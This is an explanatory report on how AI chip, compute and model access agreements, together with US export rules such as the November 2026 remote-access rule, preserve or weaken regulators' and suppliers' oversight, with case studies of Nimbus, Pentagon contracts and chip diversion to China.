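# Conditions in AI compute and model access agreements that preserve oversight

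## What access agreements are and how they can weaken oversight

An access agreement is a licence, contract or accord under which one party supplies another with AI chips, computing power or AI models. Many of these agreements contain an access guarantee, which is a promise that limits the supplier's freedom to refuse, reduce or end the access. Customers have good reason to want one, since a ministry that moves its work onto a supplier's computers does not want to lose access to them in a dispute. But a guarantee can make it harder for the supplier, and for the regulators and outside evaluators who rely on the supplier, to see how the customer uses AI, judge whether that use is safe, or stop it.

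Project Nimbus is a well-documented case, a $1.2 billion contract under which Google and Amazon provide cloud computing and AI tools to the Israeli government, including its military (The Intercept, 2024). *Google Worried It Couldn't Control How Israel Uses Project Nimbus, Files Reveal* (The Intercept, 2025) describes two internal Google reports on the deal. Before Google won the contract in 2021, its staff expected "very limited visibility" into how Israel would use the software and noted that Google could not restrict which services or information the government moved to the cloud. After the win, they wrote that Israel could extend the contract to as long as 23 years, "with limited ability for Google to walk away". When reporters asked a lawyer at the Israeli finance ministry whether Google could ever terminate service, he said the tender requirements did not allow it.

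Google says that its terms of service and acceptable use policy govern the contract. Outsiders cannot check this, because the finance ministry has confirmed that the contract has amended terms and that they are confidential. The difficulty came from the contract rather than the technology. A company that runs a cloud service can usually see a good deal about how it is used and can switch it off, but Google expected the contract to take away much of that ability.

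### Chips, compute, weights and oversight

AI chips are the high-end processors that data centers use to train and run AI models. Compute is the computing power of those chips, whether the user owns or rents them. An operator links thousands of chips into a cluster, which a developer uses to train a model on large amounts of data. Training produces the model's weights, the numbers that make up the trained model. Anyone with a copy of the weights can run and alter the model. Under hosted access, the weights stay on servers that the supplier or its cloud partner controls, and the user sends requests and receives answers. Under remote access, someone uses chips over a network without possessing them.

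The supplier grants access, the recipient gets it, and the operator runs the data center. Two or three companies may share these roles. *The Geopolitical Debates Over Controlling Cloud Compute* (Tan, 2026) describes a case from November 2025 in which INF Tech, a Shanghai start-up, was using about 2,300 of Nvidia's advanced Blackwell chips through a data center in Indonesia. One agreement covered the sale of the chips, and another covered the rental of their computing power. A condition in the sale agreement would not have bound INF Tech unless the rental agreement also included it.

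Oversight capacity is the practical ability of a regulator, supplier or outside evaluator to see what an AI system or cluster is doing, judge it and stop it. A regulator that has the right to inspect but no inspectors has little oversight capacity. Tan notes that the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the US Commerce Department agency that licenses chip exports, is already stretched thin by hardware compliance alone.

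Chips receive so much attention because they are easier to control than the other inputs to AI. *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Sastry, Heim and colleagues, 2024) gives four reasons: large clusters are detectable, sellers can withhold hardware from buyers, computing power is measurable, and only a few firms perform the key steps of chip production. Data, algorithms and trained models, by contrast, are easy to copy.

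### The kinds of agreement

An export licence is a government's permit to ship controlled goods abroad. The licensing agency can attach conditions that bind the exporter and, through the exporter, the recipient. These licences have traditionally covered the hardware but not its use by others. *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026), by the law firm WilmerHale, quotes earlier BIS guidance that the service of providing computing capacity fell outside the export rules. BIS departed from that position for advanced AI chips in November 2026. Export licences also leave a domestic gap because, as Tan points out, a sale to a company operating inside the United States is not an export, even when the company has a foreign parent.

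Governments agree on political terms, and companies then sign contracts and apply for licences within those terms. The main examples are the deals that the United States announced with Gulf states in 2025. *U.S. AI Statecraft*, from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, found significant gaps in US policy on such projects, including gaps in oversight mechanisms.

Cloud contracts and compute leases give the recipient computing power while the hardware stays with the operator. PYMNTS's *SpaceX Lands Multi-Year Google Cloud Deal* reports one such deal, in which Google agreed to pay SpaceX about $920 million a month from October 2026 through June 2029 to use roughly 110,000 Nvidia processors. Google keeps ownership of its models and data, and after December 31, 2026 either side may end the contract with 90 days' notice. Chinese firms have made longer commitments,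 reserving capacity in Southeast Asia under contracts of five to seven years, according to Tan.

In a model procurement contract, a customer such as a defence ministry buys the use of a model, usually hosted, and the parties agree which uses the supplier permits and who controls the protections around the model. A transfer of weights hands over the model itself, either privately to one recipient or publicly to anyone who downloads it. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) places these options on a scale from fully private models, through access by software interface, to weights that anyone may download, with or without a restrictive licence. *Options and Motivations for International AI Benefit Sharing*, by Clare, Manning and Dennis, divides proposals to share AI's benefits internationally into the sharing of resources, access and financial proceeds. These proposals would mostly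 rely on the same kinds of agreement.

### Four forms of access compared

Where the chips and weights end up matters more for oversight than what the agreement is called. The table shows the supplier's position when the agreement neither expands nor reduces the supplier's powers.

| Form of access | What the supplier can still see | What it can still stop | Can it undo the access? |
|---|---|---|---|
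| Owned chips | Little after delivery | Future shipments | Not without the help of the recipient or the host state |
| Rented compute | Who the customer is, how much computing it uses and probably the general type of work | Any job, by limiting or closing the account | Yes for future use, but the customer keeps any model it has already trained |
| Hosted model | Patterns of use and, where privacy terms allow, requests and answers | Single requests, whole accounts or the model itself | Yes for future use, but the user keeps earlier answers |
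| Transferred weights | Nothing that happens on the recipient's own machines | Future versions only | No |

The entries for rented compute rely on something cloud providers already do, which is measure each customer's use in order to bill for it (Heim and Egan, *Accessing Controlled AI Chips via Infrastructure-as-a-Service*). *Governing Through the Cloud* (2024) adds that providers could likely use the data they hold to tell whether a customer is training a large model or running one for many users. The paper is a conceptual proposal, so this is likely rather than certain. It also suggests that a provider could compare a customer's declared work with its measured use and slow or refuse the job if the two did not match.

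A provider may see little of how a customer uses its services. In September 2025, Microsoft cut off some services to a unit of Israel's defence ministry after the Guardian had reported that the Israeli military was storing records of phone calls, obtained through mass surveillance of Palestinians, on Microsoft's cloud. In *Update on ongoing Microsoft review*, Smith (2025) told employees that the company had not looked at the customer's content at any point. Its reviewers worked from financial statements, internal documents and messages, and Smith credited the newspaper with information that Microsoft could not access under its privacy commitments. Microsoft had kept the power to stop the services, but it needed journalists' reporting to know when to use that power.

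### Five ways a guarantee reduces oversight

An export agency has less control over chips after they ship. Before shipment, it can withhold a licence. Afterward, it depends on the conditions it wrote into the licence and on the cooperation of the country where the chips are located. Those conditions also last only as long as the licensing requirement. When the United States lifted that requirement for the United Arab Emirates in July 2026, earlier limits on Chinese remote access to data centers there lapsed with the licences, according to Just Security's *The Trump Administration Throws Gulf AI a Lifeline* (2026). If such a deal broke down, according to an earlier Just Security article, Washington could retract or limit licences, while the host could freeze payments or even try to seize the chips. Law can restore some control. Under the BIS rule of November 2026, as National Law Review's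 *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026) explains, chips already installed abroad can need a new authorization if their use changes, though BIS still has to find out about the change.

An access agreement can also prevent a supplier from seeing how customers use its systems. Cloud companies generally say that they do not monitor their customers' workloads, Tan writes, although they have the technical means. *Closing the Remote Access Loop*, in Issues in Science and Technology, recounts that Shenzhen University, which has links to the Chinese government, used restricted Nvidia chips through Amazon's cloud, and that this came to light only because Reuters journalists combed through Chinese procurement documents. A supplier can decide to start monitoring after such a case unless it has promised not to, in which case it must wait at least until the contract ends. A promise not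 to monitor therefore weakens oversight more than the industry's usual practice does.

Long access commitments also weaken a supplier's bargaining power. A supplier that can refuse access can demand reports or inspections as a condition of granting it, and can demand more when circumstances change. Once it has promised years of access, it is limited to the terms it obtained at signing. Commitments can range from SpaceX's 90 days' notice to the possible 23 years of Nimbus. Google won the Nimbus contract more than two years before the war in Gaza began in October 2023. Andreas Schüller, a lawyer at the European Center for Constitutional and Human Rights, told The Intercept that a company must react if the risk of misuse grows over time. Google's staff had foreseen that Google would have little room to do so.

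A developer that hands over a model's weights permanently loses its means of overseeing that copy. *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* (2026) lists what a developer can do while it hosts a model, which includes monitoring use, limiting the rate of requests, investigating abuse, updating the protections, revoking access and withdrawing the model. It can do none of this with a downloaded copy. The holder can strip out the safety mechanisms and pass the result on without the developer's help or knowledge. *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* (2026) also places the critical boundary at the point where the public can download the weights. A private transfer to one careful recipient is less dangerous than a public release because fewer people hold a copy, but the supplier has no more technical control over that copy.

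A licence does not restore the oversight a developer loses when it releases a model's weights. Meta's terms prohibited military use of its open-weight models, and *Beyond the Binary* (2026) cites allegations that users put them to military use anyway as evidence that legal protections offer little practical security after release. The inference seems sound even if the allegations are false, because a developer that cannot see how its model is used has no good way to learn that someone has broken the licence, and cannot switch off the copy even if it finds out.

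Finally, a contract can waive the protections themselves. In April 2026 Google agreed to let the Pentagon use its models on classified work for "any lawful government purpose". The Decoder's *Google signs AI deal with the Pentagon*, citing The Information, reports that Google agreed to help adjust its safety filters at the government's request and received no right to veto lawful operational decisions. The agreement states that the system "is not intended for" domestic mass surveillance, or for autonomous weapons without appropriate human oversight. Charlie Bullock, a lawyer at the Institute for Law and AI, reads that wording as expressing disapproval of these uses without making them a breach of contract. OpenAI says it kept full control of the protections around its models in a February deal with the Pentagon, so the Pentagon apparently did not require this waiver from every developer.

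A waiver can also block third parties who never agreed to it. The Nimbus contract requires Google to "Reject, Appeal, and Resist Foreign Government Access Requests", which could keep foreign investigators from getting evidence the company holds. Google's staff warned that complying could put the company in breach of international legal orders. A clause that barred independent evaluators from testing a model would likewise restrict people who weren't party to the agreement.

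### The with-and-without test

One way to test whether an agreement preserves oversight is to compare what each overseer (the regulator, the supplier and the outside evaluator) could see, judge and stop with the agreement and without it. The comparison must use what would actually happen if the parties did not sign, since a recipient that fails to get chips or a model from one supplier may get them elsewhere.

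The same form of access can help some overseers and hinder others, and public release of weights is the clearest case. The supplier can no longer see how the model is used or stop that use. Outside researchers, however, can examine the model directly and compare its behavior with the developer's claims, and *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026) notes that some research on the inner workings of models requires the weights. Kembery, Bucknall and Simpson (2024), in *Position Paper*, nonetheless warn that release can reduce overall transparency, because nobody can track who uses the model or for what. Release therefore improves knowledge of the model at the expense of knowledge about its use. Whether this tradeoff is worthwhile depends on how dangerous the model is, since understanding a flaw better does not help anyone withdraw the copies that contain it.

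Refusing access also has drawbacks. Tan reports the argument that strict American conditions on cloud computing could push foreign data centers toward Chinese chips, and so out of reach of American rules. American intelligence agencies might also lose sight of some Chinese AI work, since US law lets them collect information on foreigners from US cloud providers. Neither argument is decisive at present. Chinese suppliers have a severe shortage of AI chips to export, which makes the threat to switch less credible for now, and Tan treats the value of the intelligence as an open question. Kembery and colleagues argue that overly tight limits on model access hold up safety research, which often needs more access than a chat window provides.

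The Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic in early 2026 shows the limits of a supplier's refusal. In a memorandum discussed in a University of Oxford commentary, the Pentagon had ordered its officials to put an "any lawful use" clause into all contracts within 180 days. Anthropic wanted two exceptions, for mass domestic surveillance and fully autonomous weapons. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, said the department had threatened to remove the company from government systems and label it a supply chain risk, TechInformed reported. The Pentagon then applied the label, although Amodei said the notice covered only work done directly under military contracts, according to Fortune (2026). Anthropic sued. Meanwhile the Pentagon finalised its agreement with OpenAI, and two months later it also had Google's models, on looser terms. Anthropic kept its own models out of uses it objected to, but no one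 seems to have gained oversight of the Pentagon's use of AI, because the department could get comparable models from a supplier that had asked for less.

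## Conditions on who may use the computing power

A condition on who may receive chips does little if the recipient can rent them out to someone else. In October 2023 BIS barred exports of the most advanced AI chips to companies headquartered in China, wherever the chips would be installed, but renting the same chips in a third country still appeared legal. As American controls tightened, Malaysia, Singapore, Indonesia and Thailand became some of the largest importers of AI chips, and operators there built data centers to serve Chinese customers, according to National Law Review (2026). INF Tech's rental in Indonesia was one such arrangement. Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia warns customers of new US rule* mentions allegations that Alibaba and ByteDance prefer to train their language models in Southeast Asia for the same reason.

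Customers who rent computing power use the chips through an operator, so conditions on rental mostly rely on the operator to carry them out. Under a know-your-customer check, the operator must find out who a customer is, who owns or controls it, and whom it serves. As part of this, an ownership check traces the customer up to its ultimate parent, so that a Chinese company cannot simply rent through a subsidiary in Singapore. A limit on remote access caps how much computing power the operator may give to the customers these checks identify.

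BIS first tried warning exporters. In May 2025 it told them that they might need a licence to supply a foreign cloud provider that trained AI models for Chinese parties, as Mondaq's *BIS Lays Groundwork For More 'High Probability'‑Based Enforcement* (2025) explains. That requirement depended on the exporter knowing that the models could be used for military intelligence or weapons of mass destruction. An exporter with no reason to suspect such a use did not have to apply, so it had little incentive to ask how the models would be used.

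### The November 2026 rule on remote access

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) released "Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors" (RIN 0694-AK50) on November 16, 2026, and the rule took effect three days later. It is an interim final rule, so it binds companies while BIS still takes comments, which it will do until January 19, 2027. In *News and Updates* (2026), BIS credited the Treasury and the National Security Council with writing the rule. WilmerHale takes the credit as a sign of disagreement inside the government over whether to issue the rule.

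The new control is section 744.24 of the Export Administration Regulations. A company needs a licence to export an advanced AI chip, or a server containing one, if the company knows that the destination data center gives, or will give, covered companies access to more than 12 million TPP of computing power. The same applies to re-exports and to transfers within a foreign country. A covered company is one headquartered, or whose ultimate parent is headquartered, in Macau or any of 22 countries under a US arms embargo, including China, Russia and Iran. The control applies to data centers anywhere outside the United States. BIS decides applications case by case, and the licence exceptions that exporters often use elsewhere do not apply. The rule still applies if a company builds American chips into a foreign-made server.

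TPP is a chip's speed in trillions of operations per second multiplied by the length in bits of the numbers it works on. Where a chip can work at several lengths, the highest result counts. The measure ignores the extra speed that manufacturers advertise for calculations in which the chip can skip zeros. An H100, the Nvidia chip that many developers used to train models from 2023 on, performs about 1,979 trillion 8-bit operations per second:

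1,979 × 8 = 15,832 TPP

12,000,000 ÷ 15,832 = 757.96

So 757 H100s stay just under the threshold and 758 cross it. The B300 is a newer Nvidia chip, rated at about 13,500 trillion 4-bit operations per second:

13,500 × 4 = 54,000 TPP

12,000,000 ÷ 54,000 = 222.2

Here 223 chips are enough. National Law Review's figures for these and other chips follow the same method.

| Chip | TPP per chip | Chips needed to cross the threshold |
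|---|---|---|
| Nvidia H100 or H200 | 15,832 | 758 |
| AMD MI325X | 20,919 | 574 |
| Nvidia B200 | 36,000 | 334 |
| Nvidia B300 | 54,000 | 223 |

If INF Tech's 2,300 Blackwell chips were B200s, they came to about 83 million TPP, almost seven times the threshold.

The threshold is low for a commercial data center. The 758 H100s would fill 95 servers and draw roughly a megawatt, while the guidance of May 2025 had asked exporters to look closely at data centers above 10 megawatts. The threshold is also less than half of what a single customer could have bought each year without a licence under the AI Diffusion Rule, the earlier framework that BIS never enforced. A single developer could still do a lot of computing below it. A company that rented 757 H100s for a year and got 40% of their rated 8-bit speed would complete about 1.9 × 10^25 operations, nearly twice the 10^25 at which the European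 Union's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk. Because the threshold measures capacity regardless of time, a customer could rent 750 H100s for two years without crossing it, even though renting 800 for a weekend would cross it.

An operator cannot get under the threshold by splitting a customer's computing power across several buildings, because the threshold applies to the total across "linked data centers". These are separate sites that use a network to share resources, balance workloads and replicate data "as a unified whole" (quoted in Legal 500's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule On Remote Access To Supercomputing Capabilities*, 2026). A digital link between sites is enough to meet this definition. But a customer could apparently rent 700 H100s from each of several unrelated operators without any of them crossing the threshold. This would be awkward for training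 one large model, which needs fast connections between chips, but much less so for running finished models or many smaller experiments.

### Whose use counts, and who has to know

The threshold covers computing power that a data center provides "to or for" a covered company. Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026) explains that BIS reads "for" broadly in the preamble. The word includes access for a customer from an unrestricted country that trains models for a covered company, takes part in such training or supplies it with models. Without this reading, a Chinese developer could hire a firm in Malaysia to rent the chips and do the training on its behalf. The broad reading also makes compliance harder for operators, because their customer lists don't show what customers do for their own clients.

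The licence requirement depends on the exporter's knowledge, which in export law includes awareness of a high probability. Such a rule normally gives sellers some reason to avoid finding out, which BIS addresses in a note to the new section. To show that it lacks knowledge, an exporter must obtain information about the data center's own customer checks and be able to give it to BIS. Those checks must establish whether persons from Macau or an embargoed country own or control any customer, directly or indirectly. If the data center cannot or will not provide enough information, BIS presumes that the exporter knew of the restricted use unless the exporter resolves the doubt before shipping.

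This presumption is probably the most useful part of the rule for oversight. Ignorance is no longer a defence, and an operator that wants chips has a commercial reason to keep records that a regulator can later read. The presumption also does not require inspections by BIS, which has few staff to spare.

For chips already installed abroad, BIS treats a later change to restricted access above the threshold as a transfer within the country, and whoever makes the change needs a licence. WilmerHale notes that this rule binds operators that had no part in importing the hardware, with no exception for American-owned ones. Jones Day's *United States Imposes License Requirements On Remote Access To Significant Computing Power* (2026) explains that suppliers that ship without a licence must tell the recipient about this duty when they ship. In practice, the operator will be the one to notice a new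 customer from a restricted country, and it also earns money from serving that customer.

Data centers that provided such access before the rule have until February 17, 2027, 90 days from November 19, to obtain a licence if they want to continue. The wording leaves doubt about who must apply. BIS refers to centers that provide "significant" computing power without defining the word, although it seems to mean the 12 million TPP threshold. WilmerHale also points out that the rule does not identify the prohibition that such a licence would lift.

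A data center may give a covered company unlimited computing power without a licence if the company uses it only for a commercial recommender system, which is software that ranks, filters or suggests products and content to users. This presumably lets Chinese shopping and video platforms carry on their ordinary business. Systems that generate new content do not qualify, and whoever relies on the exemption must file a report with BIS. Compliance is hard to check because the chips that rank videos can also train a language model, and the report contains only what the filer declares.

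### The licence requirement for five more countries

A second control covers Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, whatever the chips are for. (The rule has separate terms for the United Arab Emirates.) BIS considers these five countries a high diversion risk, and exporters now need a licence to send advanced AI chips to them or move chips within them. When it reviews an application, BIS weighs American security interests, how well the country's own export controls work and how much its government cooperates on enforcement, according to National Law Review's earlier article on the rule.

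Recipients with an American headquarters or ultimate parent need no licence if the supplier reports to BIS every month. Each report lists the parties and their ultimate parents, any further end users, the destination, the product, its TPP and the quantity. This gives BIS a running inventory of American-owned chips in the five countries, which it would otherwise have to assemble from customs records. The inventory doesn't show who rents the chips after delivery. An American-owned data center in Malaysia can still take Chinese customers, and only the 12 million TPP control limits how much computing power it may give them.

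### The burden of checking a customer's customers

A chip seller now has to look at two layers of companies, the data centers that buy from it and the customers that rent from those data centers. Legal 500's *Why BIS’s New Remote-access Rule Turns Cloud Architecture Into An Export-control Issue* (2026), by the firm Torres Trade Law, explains that this is difficult because several customers may share the same machines, workloads may move between connected sites, and intermediaries may hide who finally gets the computing power. A customer's name, a shipping address and a signed statement of end use may no longer be enough. The data center operator needs corporate records to find its customers' parents and engineering records to work out how much TPP each customer can reach.

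Some of this work is easy, since cloud providers already measure use for billing and converting a number of chips into TPP takes one multiplication. Tracing ownership takes more work, and is probably hardest for small operators that rent to many foreign firms. An operator may also be reluctant to give its customer list to a chip seller, because the list is valuable and some chip sellers invest in rival clouds. An agreement could let an outside auditor examine the list and give the seller only the result. BIS might not accept this, because it expects the exporter itself to obtain "sufficient information".

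Nvidia has set a simpler condition. In the summer of 2026 its sales staff began telling cloud companies that at least 51% of their revenue must come from customers outside China, according to Financial Times reporting summarised in TechRadar's *Nvidia reportedly tells data center customers to trim exposure*. Nvidia also cut the number of Asian companies approved to buy its AI chips by more than half during the year. Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia tells data center operators to limit business from Chinese customers* adds that the 51% condition applies worldwide but only to new contracts, and that Nvidia seems not to have put it in writing. One Singapore-based cloud provider complained that it was hard to find enough customers who were neither Chinese nor American.

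A share of revenue is easy to calculate, but it measures computing power poorly. An operator with 100,000 H100s could earn 40% of its revenue by renting 40,000 of them to Chinese firms. That operator would meet Nvidia's condition while exceeding the BIS threshold by a factor of more than fifty. The condition is also unwritten, so outsiders have nothing to check, and a cloud company that broke it could dispute what the salesperson had said.

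### What ownership checks miss

Rules rely on headquarters and share registers because these are fairly easy to look up, but exporters have still had trouble with the headquarters test. Crowell & Moring's *BIS Confirms Advanced Chip License Requirements Extend to D:5 and Macau-Headquartered Entities* (2026) reports that in May 2026 BIS had to confirm that the 2023 restriction on chips for Chinese-headquartered companies still applied to their subsidiaries abroad, after the industry had come to doubt it.

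A numerical ownership test is clear, but evaders can structure their holdings to fall just below the threshold. In September 2025 BIS extended its blacklist to any company at least 50% owned by listed companies, and told exporters to treat a significant minority stake as a warning sign. It suspended the rule for a year in November 2025 under a trade truce with China. A 49% stake can give its holder real control, especially together with a loan, a supply contract or a friendly director. The remote-access rule is meant to cover such cases with the phrase "direct or indirect ownership or control", which Holland & Knight read as broader than the usual search for an ultimate parent. According to the preamble, the aim is to stop companies from avoiding the rule through restructurings or spinoffs.

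Some ties do not appear in company records. Megaspeed, a Singapore-based data center company, was a major Nvidia customer that already faced allegations of helping to provide restricted chips to China. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) recounts an October 2026 New York Times report that US intelligence officials had concluded that a former Megaspeed executive was a Chinese intelligence asset. These allegations are unproven. But if the officials are right, an ordinary check of owners and headquarters would not have found the connection, and a supplier would have needed help from an intelligence service to find it.

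A customer with no Chinese owner may also train a model for a Chinese client. Because "for" has a wide meaning, this is unlawful above the threshold, but checking who owns the customer will not detect it. The operator would have to ask what the customer is training and for whom, and then find a way to verify the answer.

The domestic gap in export licensing also remains. National Law Review concludes that the rule's text does not cover computing power rented from an American facility. A Chinese company may therefore rent 5,000 H100s in Virginia without triggering a control that applies to 800 in Johor. This gap is less serious for oversight than it first appears, because American authorities can serve a warrant on an operator in Virginia, but the rule does not require the operator to find out who its customers are.

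### The conditions on H200 sales to China

Ten months before the remote-access rule, the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) opened a legal route for selling some AI chips to China. Its *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026), published on January 15, replaced a policy of refusal with case-by-case review for Nvidia's H200, AMD's MI325X and similar chips. The exporter has to make the certifications listed in the Federal Register (2026) and meet further conditions on volume and users. These conditions have quite different purposes.

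| Condition | Main purpose | What an overseer learns from it |
|---|---|---|
| Sufficient supply of the chip in the United States | Supply for American buyers | Nothing about use |
| No diversion of chip-making capacity from American buyers | Supply for American buyers | Nothing about use |
| Volume sent to China no more than 50% of the volume sold in the United States | Supply, and some limit on China's total computing power | How much went to China |
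| Independent testing in the United States | Proof that the chip matches the licence | The chip's performance before shipment |
| Adequate security procedures at the recipient | Oversight | How the recipient says it protects the chips |
| Screening of the recipient's own customers | Oversight | Who uses the chips, if the recipient checks honestly |
| Disclosure of remote users | Oversight | Who is to have access over a network |

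The 50% cap is a weak security measure because it rises with American sales. If Nvidia sells twice as many H200s in the United States, it is allowed to send twice as many to China, whatever Chinese buyers do with them. The testing requirement also lets the government collect the 25% share of these sales that President Trump announced in December 2025. The government charges it as a tariff when the chips, which are made in Taiwan, enter the United States for testing.

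The customer screening resembles the check in the remote-access rule. Morgan Lewis' *Key US Export Controls Considerations for Global Data Center Projects* (2026) explains that exporters must require the final recipients to vet their customers, so that unauthorised parties, particularly those on US blacklists or with ties to foreign militaries, cannot use the chips remotely. Here, though, the vetting company is Chinese, and the user it is supposed to exclude may be part of its own government. Refusing that customer would take some courage, and reporting it to Washington would take more. Under the remote-access rule, the check is done by an operator in a third country, which usually has less to fear from Beijing and wants to keep buying American chips.

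The legal route has not satisfied Chinese demand for newer chips. According to TechRadar, a rack of B300s, which the H200 rule does not cover, sold for about $2.8 million in China in October 2026, compared with roughly $600,000 elsewhere. This price gap still gives Chinese developers a strong reason to rent abroad.

### Whether the rule restates old law

BIS maintains that part of the rule is not new. The 2023 restriction, in section 744.23 of the regulations, covers exports of advanced chips "for an entity" with headquarters in China. In the November 2026 preamble, BIS wrote that this control "is not, and has never been limited only to" direct exports to such companies. BIS reads it as also covering chips that a Chinese company buys through someone else, and chips in a data center where a Chinese company is the exclusive or primary remote user, with more than 50% of the total computing power.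 BIS advises companies that broke the restriction under this reading to disclose the violation themselves.

The 50% test and the new threshold cover different cases. If one Chinese firm rents all 500 H100s in a data center, it has access to about 7.9 million TPP, which is below the new threshold but falls under the 2023 restriction as BIS now reads it. A Chinese customer that rents a tenth of a data center's 100,000 H100s has access to 158 million TPP, which exceeds the new threshold, but the 2023 restriction doesn't apply because the customer is not the primary user.

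The record before 2026 mostly counts against BIS. BIS advised in 2009 that computing services fall outside the export rules, and confirmed this in 2014. In October 2023, the month it issued the restriction, it acknowledged that China might use rented computing power to undermine its controls and wrote that it "continues to evaluate how it may approach this through a regulatory response". It would have had little reason to write this if it believed it had already closed the gap. When BIS corrected the rules in 2024, Akin Gump's *Commerce Issues Corrections Rule* treated limits on cloud access as something BIS might still add. Mondaq's *Throwing Away The Toaster* (May 2025) took the October 2023 statement as an admission that the semiconductor rules did not then cover rental.

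BIS has a reasonable answer. The 2009 advice dealt with whether renting out computing power is itself an export, whereas the 2023 restriction deals with the earlier shipment of the chips. If a data center orders 2,000 chips because a Chinese firm has already agreed to rent all of them, it is natural to say that the chips are for that firm. The argument is much weaker if an operator bought chips for general business and a Chinese customer later came to rent 51% of the capacity. Even if a court accepted BIS's reading, companies could fairly reply that nobody had told them about a 50% test until November 2026. A private agreement can avoid this kind of dispute by defining indirect use, and the share of capacity that counts, when the parties sign.

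BIS's authority over later changes of use is also uncertain. The Export Control Reform Act of 2018 lets BIS control exports, re-exports and transfers of goods, software and technology. When a data center takes on a new customer, the chips stay in place and keep the same owner, but BIS calls this a transfer. WilmerHale doubts that the statute supports every part of the rule, and notes that BIS had asked Congress for a new law on remote access.

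### The Remote Access Security Act

The House of Representatives passed the Remote Access Security Act (H.R. 2683) on January 12, 2026, by 369 votes to 22. The bill would let the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) regulate remote access, including by issuing licences and imposing penalties, according to Crowell & Moring's *House Passes Remote Access Security Act* (2026). BIS would no longer have to treat a new rental customer as a transfer of chips in order to regulate the rental. Because the power would not depend on an export, it might also extend to data centers inside the United States, though BIS would still have to write a rule to use it.

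The bill has not become law. Two Republican and two Democratic senators sponsor a Senate version, S. 3519. Tom's Hardware reported that by mid-November 2026 the House bill had waited in the Senate for ten months, and Nvidia was already warning chip buyers that the bill's passage could expose them to legal risk. If the Senate does not pass the bill before the current Congress ends on January 3, 2027, it lapses and its sponsors will have to reintroduce it. Lau and colleagues wrote on December 1 that lawmakers of both parties were pressing for stricter chip controls in the year-end defense bill, which could carry similar provisions into law sooner.

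## Conditions on where the chips are

An operator can check who uses its chips only while it has them. A buyer in Malaysia may pass every ownership check, take delivery of its servers and then ship them to China. This is an example of diversion, which means moving chips, or access to them, to a place or user the agreement does not allow. Suppliers and governments try to prevent diversion by setting conditions that allow each chip to be located after delivery.

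### How many chips smugglers have taken to China

By the end of 2025, smugglers had brought computing power equal to about 660,000 H100s into China, according to the median estimate in Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026), with a 90% range of 290,000 to 1.6 million. The median would be roughly a third of China's AI computing power.

Epoch AI, a research group that tracks trends in AI, estimated the figure in two ways, because every smuggled chip has to leave the legal supply chain and then find a buyer in China. To estimate diversion, it added up the chips that indictments and news reports described as diverted or missing in 2024 and 2025, about 282,000 H100-equivalents. It then adjusted the total down for false or exaggerated allegations and up for undetected smuggling. To estimate resale, it multiplied the number of sellers on the Chinese grey market (38 to 150 in 2024) by the number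 of chips each might sell in a year (204 to 12,000). Simulations that varied these inputs gave a median of about 530,000 for diversion and 700,000 for resale, and Epoch AI blended the two estimates.

The range is wide mainly because nobody knows what share of smuggling is detected. Epoch AI assumes between 10% and 80%, with a median of 25% based partly on detection rates for tax evasion and corporate fraud. The diversion part of the estimate also relies on two cases that were unproven when it came out, involving Megaspeed, the Singapore data center company, and Supermicro, an American server maker. Prosecutors accuse Supermicro employees of diverting $2.5 billion of Nvidia chips through a front company. Together, the two cases account for about 252,000 of the 282,000.

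Other estimates support this. The Center for a New American Security (CNAS 2025) put the median for 2024 at around 140,000 chips. Epoch AI's figure for that year is 169,000, but it isn't fully independent because it uses part of CNAS's method. Customs records are better evidence because they don't depend on journalists or prosecutors. Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* reports that China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of exports to China. Trade figures can disagree for innocent reasons, but this gap is large.

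Nvidia told reporters in October 2026 that the chip diversion found so far was insignificant compared with the capacity China already has, according to Infobae's *Nvidia dijo en privado a un congresista que sí puede rastrear sus* (2026). But the alleged cases alone add up to about a quarter of the computing power that China made itself or imported legally, so Nvidia's claim is hard to accept unless most of the allegations are false.

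Megaspeed is the clearest example of a gap between the chips a company imported and the chips found at its sites. Between its founding in 2023 and November 2025, it imported at least 136,000 Nvidia chips. Nvidia then catalogued equipment at Megaspeed's sites equivalent to some 86,000 chips, according to reporting quoted by Epoch AI. Chips in transit or storage might explain some of the gap of about 50,000, and Epoch AI's model allows for the possibility that none went to China. The United States has opened a criminal investigation into alleged smuggling by the company. Megaspeed says it complies with export law and will cooperate, Infobae reports.

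### Clauses that keep chips findable

All the other conditions depend on a list of serial numbers. The exporter records each chip's number, site and owner at delivery, and the recipient updates the list after every move, repair or sale. Without the list, an inspector who finds 86,000 chips in a building cannot know that there should be 136,000.

| Condition | What the recipient must do | Main weakness |
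|---|---|---|
| Serial-number inventory | List every chip with its site and owner, and keep the list current | The list contains only what the recipient declares, and a label can end up on a different machine |
| Limits on resale and relocation | Get consent before selling or moving a chip | Someone has to discover a move made without consent |
| Reports of loss | Tell the supplier or the government promptly about any chip it cannot account for | A recipient that sold the chip illegally will not report it |
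| Inspection rights | Admit inspectors and let them choose which chips to see | A visit covers only the day on which it takes place |
| Location verification | Keep the chips connected so that they can answer signals | The answer gives a broad area and not the user |

The wording of these clauses matters most when a chip breaks, because a recipient that may scrap chips without supervision can write off a working one and sell it. *Amendment to Rules Comm. Print 119–33* (Huizenga, 2026), a draft of the Chip Security Act, would let an American company vouch for its own chips only if the Commerce Department is satisfied that the company keeps continuous and secure control of them, including their repair and disposal.

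A duty to report loss is more useful when it also covers the supplier, which usually has less to hide. Burga's *Conditional Export Controls on AI Chips* includes a draft clause requiring exporters to tell BIS immediately of any evidence that someone is defeating a chip's security features. BIS could then withdraw its approval of that chip model. An exporter might hesitate to report a flaw that could lead to this, so the clause would probably also need a penalty for failing to report.

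### Inspection by random sample

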